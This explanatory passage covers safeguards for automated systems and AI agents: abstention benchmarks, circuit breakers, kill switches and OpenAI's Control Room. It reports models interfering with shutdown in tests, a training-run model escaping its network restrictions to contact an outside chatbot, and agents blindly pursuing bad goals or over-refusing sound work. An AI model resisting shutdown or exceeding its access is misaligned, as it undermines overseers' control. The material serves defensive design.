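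Half of the tasks in this benchmark are faulty, but most real requests are sound, so in real use a caution would cause more false stops for each faulty request it catches. If an agent handled 10,000 requests and 1 in 100 were faulty (an invented rate), the strong caution would lead Gemini 3 Flash to catch about 31 more of the 100 faulty requests and wrongly stop about 600 more of the sound ones, or about 19 false stops for each extra faulty request caught. Opus would catch about 14 more and wrongly stop nearly 2,200 more, or over 150 false stops for each.

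Whether the strong check is worth using depends on how much harm a false stop does and how much a correct one prevents, so a business could require it only before actions that are expensive or impossible to undo. The models don't make this distinction themselves. In AgentAbstain, they declined about as often when the task would change something as when it only required a report.

Shayegani and colleagues also tested adding cautions to the prompt on all 90 of their tasks. Telling the agent to pause and reflect before each step cut blind pursuit from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. A simpler prompt, which told the agent to consider safety and feasibility, cut Opus 4's completion of the bad goals from 38.9% to 12.2%. Most other models improved less, and one small model became slightly worse under the reflective prompt. These effects are large, but the test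 included no sound tasks, so it does not show how much useful work the cautions would also have stopped.

#### Changing the software around the model

An agent also has a harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, tools and stopping rules. Chen and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the harness of GPT-5.5 without retraining the model. Over eight rounds, the search generated changes and kept the highest-scoring version.

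When the search rewarded only correct abstention, the score on the command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But the search had used those same tasks to choose between versions of the harness, and the researchers did not measure whether the gain carried over to new command-line obstacles. They did test 32 new blocked tasks in a simulated shop, where correct abstention stayed at 25%. The share of new sound tasks that the agent solved there fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

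A second search rewarded both abstaining correctly and finishing sound tasks. The resulting harness solved 59.4% of the new sound tasks in the shop and refused none, so ordinary work no longer suffered. It abstained correctly on 10 of the 32 blocked tasks, compared with 8 before, a difference too small to be meaningful. Rewarding both behaviours seems to prevent over-refusal, but these results don't show that it teaches an agent to recognise new obstacles.

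In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had the harness, rather than the model, declare tasks abandoned, and it did so on 53 of 64 blocked tasks. They gave the agent no credit because the model had not made those decisions. That is the right way to score a test of a model's judgement, but someone who has to make a system safe may not care which component declines a task, provided that it also lets sound tasks through.

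#### Checking each action in code

Gao and colleagues rely on such a component. Their system turns a company's written policy into program code, which checks every action the agent proposes before it runs. The code can approve the action, ask for more information, call for a further test of the situation, or block it. The agent can't override this check by arguing, so the check works as an interlock. The scoring also counts a justified refusal as a success when no safe solution exists, which removes the incentive to complete the task unsafely.

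Across four language models, the complete system safely finished 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks than the strongest competing method for improving a harness. The system also keeps a record of the situation and learns about hidden side effects, so this gain doesn't show how much the code check contributes by itself.

The check can enforce only rules that somebody has written down, and it needs accurate facts to apply them. If assigning the equipment has silently changed its priority, code that relies on the old priority will approve a transfer that the policy forbids. A policy check may also miss a contradiction between a traveller's rebooking terms, since each action may be permitted on its own. A designer can still use code to block the cancellation until the agent has found a replacement flight that meets every term.

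## Building automatic stops

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit, so it can catch some problems that nobody foresaw, whereas a check on each action can catch only those that somebody wrote a rule for. (Researchers also use the name for an unrelated training method that interrupts a language model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text.) The main difficulties are choosing what to measure and restarting the system afterwards.

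### The software circuit breaker

Suppose an online shop sends each payment to a separate payment service. If the service hangs, requests left waiting for an answer use up the shop's computing capacity until the shop stops working too. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising a remedy. The shop sends its requests through a small piece of code that counts failures and stops passing requests on after too many.

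The breaker has three states, named after electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a delay, the breaker lets one request through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another delay.

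In outline, the code looks like this:

```
when a request arrives:
    if CLOSED: send it
    if OPEN and RETRY_DELAY has passed: become HALF-OPEN, send it as a trial
    otherwise: refuse it at once

when a request fails while CLOSED:
    record the time of the failure
    if there were THRESHOLD failures within the last WINDOW: become OPEN

when the trial succeeds: become CLOSED and forget old failures
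when the trial fails:    become OPEN and start the delay again
```

The simplest breakers have no half-open state, so a person has to reset them, as with the electrical breakers in a house. *Circuit Breaker* recommends that staff also be able to trip and reset automatic breakers by hand.

#### One run with numbers

Say the shop sends 10 payments a second and gives up on any request after one second. The threshold is five failures, the window is 10 seconds and the retry delay is 30 seconds. The payment service hangs at noon and recovers 40 seconds later.

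| Time | Event | State of the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The service hangs | Closed |
| 12:00:01.0 | The first request times out | Closed |
| 12:00:01.4 | The fifth request times out | Open |
| 12:00:31.4 | The breaker sends a trial request | Half-open |
| 12:00:32.4 | The trial times out | Open |
| 12:00:40.0 | The service recovers | Open |
| 12:01:02.4 | The breaker sends a second trial | Half-open |
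| 12:01:02.5 | The trial succeeds | Closed |

With the breaker, about 15 requests each waited a full second for nothing, compared with about 400 without it. But the breaker also made about 225 false stops, refusing payments after the service had recovered. The shop needn't lose these sales, because it can queue the refused payments and process them later.

A retry delay of five seconds would have cut those 225 refusals to about 25, but six trials would have failed instead of one. For a single shop that is clearly better. If a thousand shops use the same service, though, their breakers may all open at about the same time, and then a thousand trials arrive together every six seconds while the service is restarting. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the delay gives the system time to fix whatever caused the failure, so the usual restart time is a sensible starting point. Adding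 a random amount to each shop's delay keeps the trials from arriving together.

#### Choosing the threshold and the window

A threshold of five failures in 10 seconds may be too low. Suppose brief, independent network faults cause 1% of payments to fail on an ordinary day. Chance alone would produce five failures within 10 seconds roughly a hundred times a day. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce this to about twice a year, and in the run above the breaker would have opened only half a second later. Real faults tend to come in bursts, so a designer should check a proposed threshold against records of normal operation.

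The example in *Circuit Breaker* resets the failure count after every success, so the breaker opens only after five failures in a row. With a 1% failure rate, that would happen by chance about once in 30 years. But this version is slow to detect a partial failure. If one payment in five starts to fail, it takes six and a half minutes on average to open, whereas a breaker set to open after ten failures within 10 seconds would take about five seconds.

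The article also suggests tripping at a failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different thresholds for different errors, perhaps 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections. A rate also needs a minimum number of requests, because when traffic is low, a single failure can put the rate at 100%. Some errors shouldn't count at all. A service that declines an expired card is working correctly, so a run of expired cards shouldn't cut off everyone's payments.

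### Measuring the right thing

A breaker that counts failed requests would not have helped at Knight Capital, where a faulty router kept buying and selling shares after customers' orders were complete. The exchanges accepted those trades, so the breaker would have recorded four million successes. Contradictory commands often look normal one at a time, so to catch them a monitor has to test an invariant, a condition that should hold whatever the instructions are.

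| System | Condition that should always hold | Time allowed before a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Order router | The shares traded for an order never exceed the shares the customer ordered | None |
| Airliner's tail | The elevator and the stabilizer do not work against each other | A few seconds |
| Building | The heater and the cooler do not both run in one room | A few minutes |
| Internet directory | The name of a working service has at least one address | None |

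The time allowance prevents false trips, such as when a pilot pushes the wheel before adjusting the trim and briefly puts the two tail surfaces out of line. At Nagoya, the autopilots tilted the stabilizer about 7° against the first officer's push. If the stabilizer moved at a steady speed, a five-second limit would have stopped them after about 2°.

Designers can set these conditions without knowing how a conflict will arise. The rule for the order router would catch problems caused by a typing mistake or a duplicated message, as well as by Knight's reused flag. But the monitor needs data that doesn't come from the system it checks. At Knight, a monitor that relied on the router's broken count would have detected no problem.

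The monitor also has to be in the right place. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router, but the SEC faulted it for having no adequate control immediately before the orders went to the market. One existing control kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price on offer when the router received it. It didn't limit the number of shares, and it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 that caused the trouble.

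#### What an enforced limit would have done at Knight

The unwanted trades collected in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight had given this account a position limit of $2 million, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, Knight's unwanted positions (shares bought plus shares sold) grew at an average rate of

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / 2,700 s ≈ $2.5 million per second.

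At that rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds.

This figure is rough. The positions probably didn't grow at a constant rate, and the first seconds may have been slower than average because the fault spread from one server to eight during an attempted repair. The totals are also net positions, so the calculation omits trading that cancelled out when the router both bought and sold the same share. Other trades in the account might already have used up part of the limit, and orders already on their way to an exchange would have pushed the position somewhat past it.

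Because of those other trades, a $2 million limit might often have tripped for innocent reasons. But when harm grows this quickly, even a very loose limit prevents most of it. At the average rate, Knight would have reached a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. If it had then lost the same proportion of its position as it actually did, about 7%, it would have lost around $7 million instead of more than $460 million.

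Knight instead had a monitoring tool called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. According to the SEC, it sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also ran late and produced inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, which is when a monitor is most needed. A designer can partly fix this problem by having the breaker halt the system if it has received no new figures for, say, five seconds.

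Knight already had the technology for an automatic limit. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of its strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### Market-wide trading halts

Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 shares by more than 10% but did not trigger the breaker that covers the whole American stock market. That breaker measures the fall in an index of many shares, and Knight was buying some shares while selling others.

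Exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their industry advisers, describes how the limits changed. From 1988, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then 12%) in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400 (then 19%). As share prices rose, these limits came to represent smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, a fall of just 4.5% stopped the market for half an hour, and soon after it reopened, a further fall closed it for the day. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 without any halt.

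The general consensus was that the halts had been unnecessary, in other words false stops. The exchanges replaced the points with percentages in 1998, starting at 10%. Then in May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, just short of the new limit. The present limits are a compromise between these two experiences. They use the S&P 500, a broader index:

| Fall since the previous day's close | Effect |
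|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither happens from 3:25 p.m. onwards. After 1997, nothing triggered a market-wide halt until the start of the Covid pandemic, which triggered four in ten days:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Fall at the close |
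|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after each reopening, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. This is decent evidence that the halts did no great damage, but weaker evidence that they helped, because prices might have settled in those 15 minutes anyway. The group was also partly reviewing its members' own work. In March 2022 the SEC made the rule permanent and required exchanges to take part in industry-wide tests.

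#### China's four-day experiment

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a similar breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the main index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes that day.

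Regulators suspended the breaker from the following day. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the fall but said its negative effect had outweighed its positive one. Analysts told the magazine that the limits were too low and too close together. With only two percentage points between a short pause and a full closure, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed.

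#### Does an approaching limit speed up selling?

If traders expect a halt, some sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which this happens and looks for signs of it in real trading. The data were trades in S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the index) between 2013 and 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an account from MIT's business school. As the market approached a limit, prices swung more widely, large falls became more likely and trading increased. But a market near its limit has usually fallen sharply that day, and prices would swing widely on such a day even without a breaker.

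Jian and colleagues compared China's four days with a breaker to a period without one, when the index also moved far enough that a breaker would have stopped trading. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit. Without it, the distance to the same levels made no significant difference. However, the breaker did not make prices more likely to fall from one moment to the next, nor did it raise ordinary volatility. Four days is also a very small sample.

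Other studies found no magnet effect. The working group noted that on 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell about 6.1% without reaching the 7% limit, and that on the four halt days prices settled at various levels that had little to do with the limits. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that traders traded less aggressively just before those halts, although the federation represents the exchanges that run them. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed near the limit.

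These results may be compatible. Traders have more reason to hurry before a closure for the rest of the day than before a short pause with a certain reopening. If so, the magnet effect depends on how much people stand to lose by waiting, and a designer can weaken it by making the first stop short and putting the next one well beyond it. A designer can also base the trigger on something other than price. In a model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility causes less of this trouble than one triggered by a price level. This matters only where somebody can anticipate the breaker. A payment request doesn't speed up because a limit is near, but customers will rush to take their money out if they hear that a bank is about to freeze withdrawals.

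### Repeated trips and restarting

South Korea's exchange has halted trading far more often recently. On 28 July 2026, its main index, the KOSPI, stayed more than 8% down for over a minute, which triggered a 20-minute halt, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Trading was halted again the next day. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted that halt as the eighth, so there had been at least eight that year, compared with six in the American market between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

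Repeated trips can mean that the limit is too tight, or that something is wrong and the breaker is working correctly. Hui Chen of MIT, one of the economists behind the magnet model, told Vereckey that a limit should depend on how much a market normally moves, and that regulators should also look for direct signs of disorder. An 8% fall is large by most standards, so the Korean limit isn't obviously too tight, but eight halts in seven months justify examining it. In software, a breaker could stay open after, say, its third trip in an hour until a person has looked for the cause.

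Korea also has a smaller stop, called a sidecar. *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall* (Han, 2026) describes one that suspended only computer-generated sell orders, for five minutes, after futures had been down more than 5% for at least a minute. A partial stop does less harm when triggered by a false alarm, so its limit can be tighter. But it may also be too weak. On 28 July, sidecars took effect early in the morning, and the full halt still followed.

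A single successful trial is poor evidence that a system has recovered. If a service still fails half of its requests, the trial has an even chance of succeeding, and if it does, the breaker closes but soon opens again. Requiring five successes in a row reduces that chance to about 3%. After a Korean halt, the exchange holds a 10-minute single-price auction before normal trading resumes. In the United States, following a recommendation from the 2020 review, stock index futures now resume trading five minutes before shares. This early trading works rather like a half-open state, giving traders some idea of prices before the whole market reopens.

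A restart can cause problems even when the stop was right. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that share prices swung more widely immediately after the March 2020 reopenings, although the halts also encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. Exchanges reopened at noticeably different times. A designer should expect a backlog of work at a restart and let it in gradually.

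#### When a breaker spreads the failure

A breaker can turn a small fault into a large one if it covers too much. Suppose the payment service runs on ten machines and one of them fails every request. The shop sends ten payments a second, so about one a second fails, and a breaker that opens after five failures will open within about five seconds. The shop then loses access to the nine healthy machines as well. A separate breaker for each machine would prevent this.

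Diverted work can do the same damage. Imagine two data centres that can each handle 100 requests a second and are each handling 60. If a breaker cuts off the first and sends everything to the second, the second has to handle 120. It starts to fail, its breaker opens too, and nobody gets an answer. It would be better to refuse 20 requests a second and answer the other 100.

Connected systems also have to stop together. In March 2020 the Chicago exchange that trades stock index futures did not receive the automatic halt signal, and its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts. In China, some companies' shares trade in two separate markets, and Kim, Suardi and Zhao studied how the 2016 halts affected both in *Unintended consequences of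 market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They concluded that the halts had delayed the market in reaching a fair price and contributed to volatility.

### Backup controllers for systems that can't stop

An aircraft in flight can't open a breaker, but it can switch to a simpler controller whose only job is to keep it safe. A monitor hands control to this backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable, so the main controller can be too complex to test fully. Engineers call this a simplex architecture, or runtime assurance. The backup can be simple enough to verify because it doesn't need to be good at the main task.

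Some American fighter aircraft, including the F-16, carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which NASA and Lockheed Martin developed. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It gives control back once the aircraft is on a safe path and the pilot is alert.

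The hard part is deciding when to take over. A simplified calculation gives the height that a recovery uses up:

*h* = *v* *t* sin *γ* + (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*),

where *v* is the speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *t* the time needed to react and roll level, and *a* the acceleration in the pull-up. The first term is the height lost before the pull-up begins, and the second is the height lost during it. With invented but plausible figures of 200 m/s, 1.5 seconds and 40 m/s² (about four times gravity), a 30° dive uses up about 280 metres and a 60° dive about 760. A fixed minimum height would therefore work badly. At 300 metres it would be too late for the steep dive, and at 800 metres it would interrupt a great deal of ordinary low flying. The monitor has to calculate continuously whether the backup could still recover from the present state, plus a margin for errors in the map and the sensors.

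The same test applies to other systems that can't stop, such as a chemical reactor that needs steady cooling. The designer has to know which states the backup can recover from, and make the system switch to the backup while it is still in one of them.

The switch must also remove the main controller completely, because a partial override like the one at Nagoya leaves two controllers working against each other. Engineers have to verify the backup in the abnormal states where it will take over. The stall protection at Nagoya did harm in such a state.

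Handing control back too early can restart the problem, just as a breaker that closes after a lucky trial can trip again. Auto-GCAS can reasonably hand control back once the pilot has recovered. But if the main controller is a program that was following two contradictory instructions, it will probably still have both, so the backup should keep control until somebody has withdrawn one of them.

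## Building and testing a kill switch

A system needs a kill switch, which stops it on command, for when somebody sees a problem that the circuit breaker's limits don't cover. Factory machines have had emergency stop buttons for decades, and the standards for those buttons are a good starting point for software.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

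| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power to its moving parts at once | Off |
| 1 | The machine slows down under control, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | The machine slows down under control and waits | On |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. After a category 2 stop the machine still has power, so a fault or a stray command could set it moving while somebody's hand is inside. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade with an electric brake might stop in four seconds with power but coast for 40 without it, and a lifting magnet drops its load when it loses power.

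Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides the machine's other functions and stays in force until somebody resets it by hand. Resetting it allows the machine to be restarted but must not itself restart the machine. The button must not be used as a substitute for guards or other protection.

In software, a category 0 stop ends a program and withdraws its access immediately. A category 1 stop first gives the program a few seconds to finish or undo its current step. A category 2 stop pauses the program but leaves its memory and passwords intact. This is fine for routine use but too weak for an emergency, because anything that can resume the program might do so by accident.

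A Category 1 stop usually suits a program that moves money between accounts, because a sudden stop could leave the money in neither. But the program has to cooperate during the few seconds it gets to finish, so something outside it should cut off its access when that time runs out, finished or not. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, which is another reason to keep the switch out of an agent's reach.

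### What a software stop must cover

A machine is in one place, but a program's work can be spread across many computers. Suppose a company runs three copies of an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Ending one of those copies leaves a good deal still going:

| What must halt | Why it may continue | How to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| New actions | A timer or an incoming email starts the agent again | Switch off the triggers |
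| Queued work | Another program sends the 200 payments already in the queue | Freeze the queue |
| Copies and child processes | The other copies are unaffected, and a program that the agent started can outlive it | Stop everything that belongs to the same job, including any software that restarts failed programs |
| Credentials | An access token (a temporary digital pass) may work until it expires | Revoke it at the service that accepts it |
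| Requests already accepted elsewhere | The bank has its own copy of the instruction | Ask the bank to cancel or return the payment |

Commercial products often have separate controls for stopping current work and preventing new work. ServiceNow, which sells software for running office work, describes one control that stops plans already in progress, another that deactivates an agent's trigger, and a third that prevents new runs from starting. Someone who knows only about the first could stop an agent's current plans, but its trigger could start it again an hour later.

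In an emergency, withdrawing the credentials first is usually best, because this also blocks copies nobody knew about. The other steps depend on an accurate list of what is running, which is hard to guarantee when agents can start other programs.

#### Why stopping a process doesn't reverse a payment

When the agent tells the bank to pay a supplier £5,000, the bank records the instruction and carries it out on its own computers, so ending the agent's process doesn't cancel the payment. To get the money back, the company has to send a new request, which the bank may refuse or the supplier may dispute. If the kill switch has revoked every credential for the account, nobody can send that request, so a member of staff should have a separate login that the switch doesn't revoke.

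A stop can also leave the company unsure whether a payment went through, if the process ends after it sends the instruction but before the bank replies. An agent that restarts and finds no record of the payment may pay again. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, called an idempotency key, so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The switch should also save a list of unanswered requests for somebody to check against the bank's records.

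### How much happens before a stop takes effect

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second. A monitor needs 120 seconds to detect a problem, a person needs 60 seconds to decide, and the stop takes effect 35 seconds later. If *r* is the rate of actions and the three times are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the number of actions that get through is

*N* = *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) = 2 × (120 + 60 + 35) = 430.

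The 35-second figure comes from *Control Room*, OpenAI's page about the kill switch it announced for its research systems in November 2026. The other figures are invented.

| Change to the system | Actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 430 |
| The stop takes effect instantly | 360 |
| The monitor stops the agent without asking a person | 310 |
| Detection takes half as long | 310 |
| The agent may act only once every 10 seconds | About 21 |

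A faster switch helps least here, because most of the delay comes before anyone uses the switch. Slowing the agent down helps most, though it also slows useful work. If ten agents share the same fault, all these numbers rise tenfold.

Designers can often delay irreversible actions without slowing down the rest. If the company holds every payment for five minutes before sending it, a stop after 215 seconds can still cancel every faulty payment, provided that it also empties the queue. The hold has to be longer than the slowest likely detection time, not the average one, because if a fault took ten minutes to detect, the faulty payments from the first five minutes would already have been sent.

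#### The September incident

In a real case from September 2026, the shutdown took much longer than in the example. During a training run at OpenAI, a model reached the live internet through a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued until somebody shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later. At two actions a second, a system would take 18,000 actions in that time.

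OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, the company reported "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". In any system with both an automatic and a manual stop, staff may assume nothing is seriously wrong because the automatic stop hasn't triggered, when in fact it has failed.

A written rule can settle this in advance. OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule is useful because it makes teams stop when they are in doubt. In September, it would have ended the run about two hours sooner. Thirty minutes is still far too long for the agent that pays invoices, which could take 3,600 actions in that time. It would be better to pause an agent like that first and investigate afterwards.

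Monitoring closely enough to raise such alerts takes considerable computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room puts the stop at the point where a model produces its output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. A researcher's job, such as a training experiment, registers with Control Room and receives an identification number.
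2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this number to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and answers the request only if it may.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system has Control Room mark its number as stopped.
5. The engine then refuses the job's further requests.

The kill switch does not depend on the researcher's own code. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI considered that code a poor place for a critical protection because many people write it and it changes often. The inference engines share a small number of code paths, so one check there covers every job. The check can also stop one job without interrupting the others, even if that job uses several models.

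OpenAI's page confirms the 35-second figure, measured from "a decision to intervene". Elsewhere the company starts the clock later, when Control Room receives the instruction. The difference matters if somebody decides to stop a job and then spends ten minutes looking for the right identification number, because the second measurement leaves out that time.

The delay comes from caching, which means reusing a recent answer instead of asking again. Without caching, an engine that handled 100 requests a second for one job would have to make 3,500 checks in 35 seconds. Reusing each answer for 35 seconds would reduce that to one check, but a job could then continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room withdrew its permission. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. One way to shorten such a delay is to send every engine a cancellation message and keep the expiry time as a backup in case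 a message gets lost.

#### What it doesn't stop

Control Room cuts off a job's supply of model output, but the job's own code keeps running. Any ordinary program that an agent had already started would presumably keep running too, since it no longer needs the model. A stop also does not undo what the agent has already done or cancel requests that other companies' computers have accepted. In the invoice example, it prevents new decisions by the agent but does not affect the queue, the credentials or the bank.

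It also covers only research. OpenAI's page describes a system for its research infrastructure, and Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* adds that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers have separate shutdown mechanisms. The system may not have covered all research at first. OpenAI's page says it connects every research workload that uses a model, but Clubic reports that at the announcement it could block experiments on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days.

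An engine started without the check would bypass the whole system, so OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for such engines.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests from research jobs. Engineers call this failing closed. It prevents anyone from disabling the stop by crashing Control Room, but it also means that any Control Room failure halts research across the whole laboratory. If Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time, research would lose nearly nine hours a year. A laboratory can probably accept that much downtime, though a hospital might not.

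The design is sound as described, but nobody outside OpenAI has yet published a test of the 35-second figure or of how the system behaves when it fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room, or how many stops followed false alerts.

### When the switch causes the outage

Cloudflare passes web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites, filtering out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its kill switch set off an outage that affected customers with about 28% of the web traffic it handles. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

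Engineers were rolling out protection against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The protection required the filter to hold more of each request in memory, 1 MB instead of 128 KB. While making this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers, so they decided to turn it off.

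The tool consisted of test rules inside the filter, and Cloudflare had a kill switch for disabling rules quickly. Staff had used the switch several times before, and this time they followed the standard procedure. But the rule they disabled was of a type called "execute", which runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type before. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and crashed. On the affected servers, nearly every request to an affected customer's site returned an error.

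| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The kill switch takes effect on the first servers |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service is back to normal |

The bug had been in the code for many years, but only in an older version of Cloudflare's software. A newer version, written in a programming language that catches this kind of mistake, handled the same change without trouble. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) says that a system designed to improve reliability harmed Cloudflare.

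A kill switch is especially prone to hidden bugs because most of its code seldom runs. Cloudflare's earlier successes with its switch were good evidence that it worked on the types of rule it had already disabled, but almost no evidence that it would work on "execute" rules. Tests therefore need to cover each type of thing the switch might have to stop.

The other problem was that the switch was controlled through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. An emergency stop needs that speed, but the engineers were only turning off a harmless testing tool. If they had tried the change on a few servers first, they would probably have seen the errors before most customers did. A designer can build both a fast route and a gradual one, and require staff to use the gradual one unless waiting would do harm.

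Cloudflare had already suffered a longer outage on 18 November 2025, also caused by a change that spread through the whole network at once. It then planned safeguards but had not finished installing them by the time of the December outage. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) set out a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all its other work.

Part of Cloudflare's response was the opposite of OpenAI's choice. If a server receives a corrupt settings file, Cloudflare wants it to return to a known good state or let traffic through without a security score, instead of refusing requests. Engineers call this failing open. Both choices are reasonable. When Control Room fails, the laboratory loses some research time, whereas an unchecked agent might break into another company. Refusing requests when Cloudflare's filter fails takes thousands of websites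 offline, while letting them through exposes those sites to possible attacks. Some customers would still rather be offline than unprotected, and Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose.

### Running a stop drill

Official advice on this subject is recent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August 2026, and three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published a guide in October. An organisation can check its own procedure against both. For the company with the invoice agent, a drill might go like this:

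1. Choose who gives the order. It should be somebody on the ordinary staff rota, without help from the engineer who built the switch, and at least one drill should take place at night. One person's order should be enough, because waiting for a second signature lets more actions through.
2. Start several agents connected to a fake bank. One is idle, one is preparing a payment, one is waiting for the bank's reply, one has started another program, and one is due to start in ten minutes.
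3. Introduce a fault and order the stop. Record when the monitor raised the alarm, when the person decided, and when the last request reached the fake bank.
4. Prove that access has ended. Try each agent's old credentials from a different computer and confirm that the bank refuses them. Try again after any scheduled jobs should have run.
5. Compare the company's records with the bank's, and account for every payment that one has and the other lacks.
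6. Disable the switch itself, and confirm that the agents stop or carry on, whichever the designer intended.
7. Restart the agents under the conditions that would apply after a real incident.

In steps 3 and 4, the evidence should come from the bank rather than the agent's own log, because an agent could stop recording its actions while still taking them.

Testing with several agents is useful because a switch that stops one may fail to stop five. Software that restarts failed programs may replace each agent as soon as it ends, or an agent still running may pick up the work of one that has stopped. The company should also practise stopping a single agent while the others continue, because staff who can only stop everything are likely to hesitate.

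#### Conditions for restarting

The person who gives the order may not know the cause, so the switch should stay in force until somebody has looked for it. Before a restart, the company should have:

- identified the fault and, if two instructions conflicted, withdrawn or changed one of them;
- reviewed the queue, so that the agents don't resume with the same faulty payments;
- settled every payment whose outcome was uncertain;
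- issued new credentials, in case something copied the old ones;
- obtained approval from somebody other than the person who needs the work finished.

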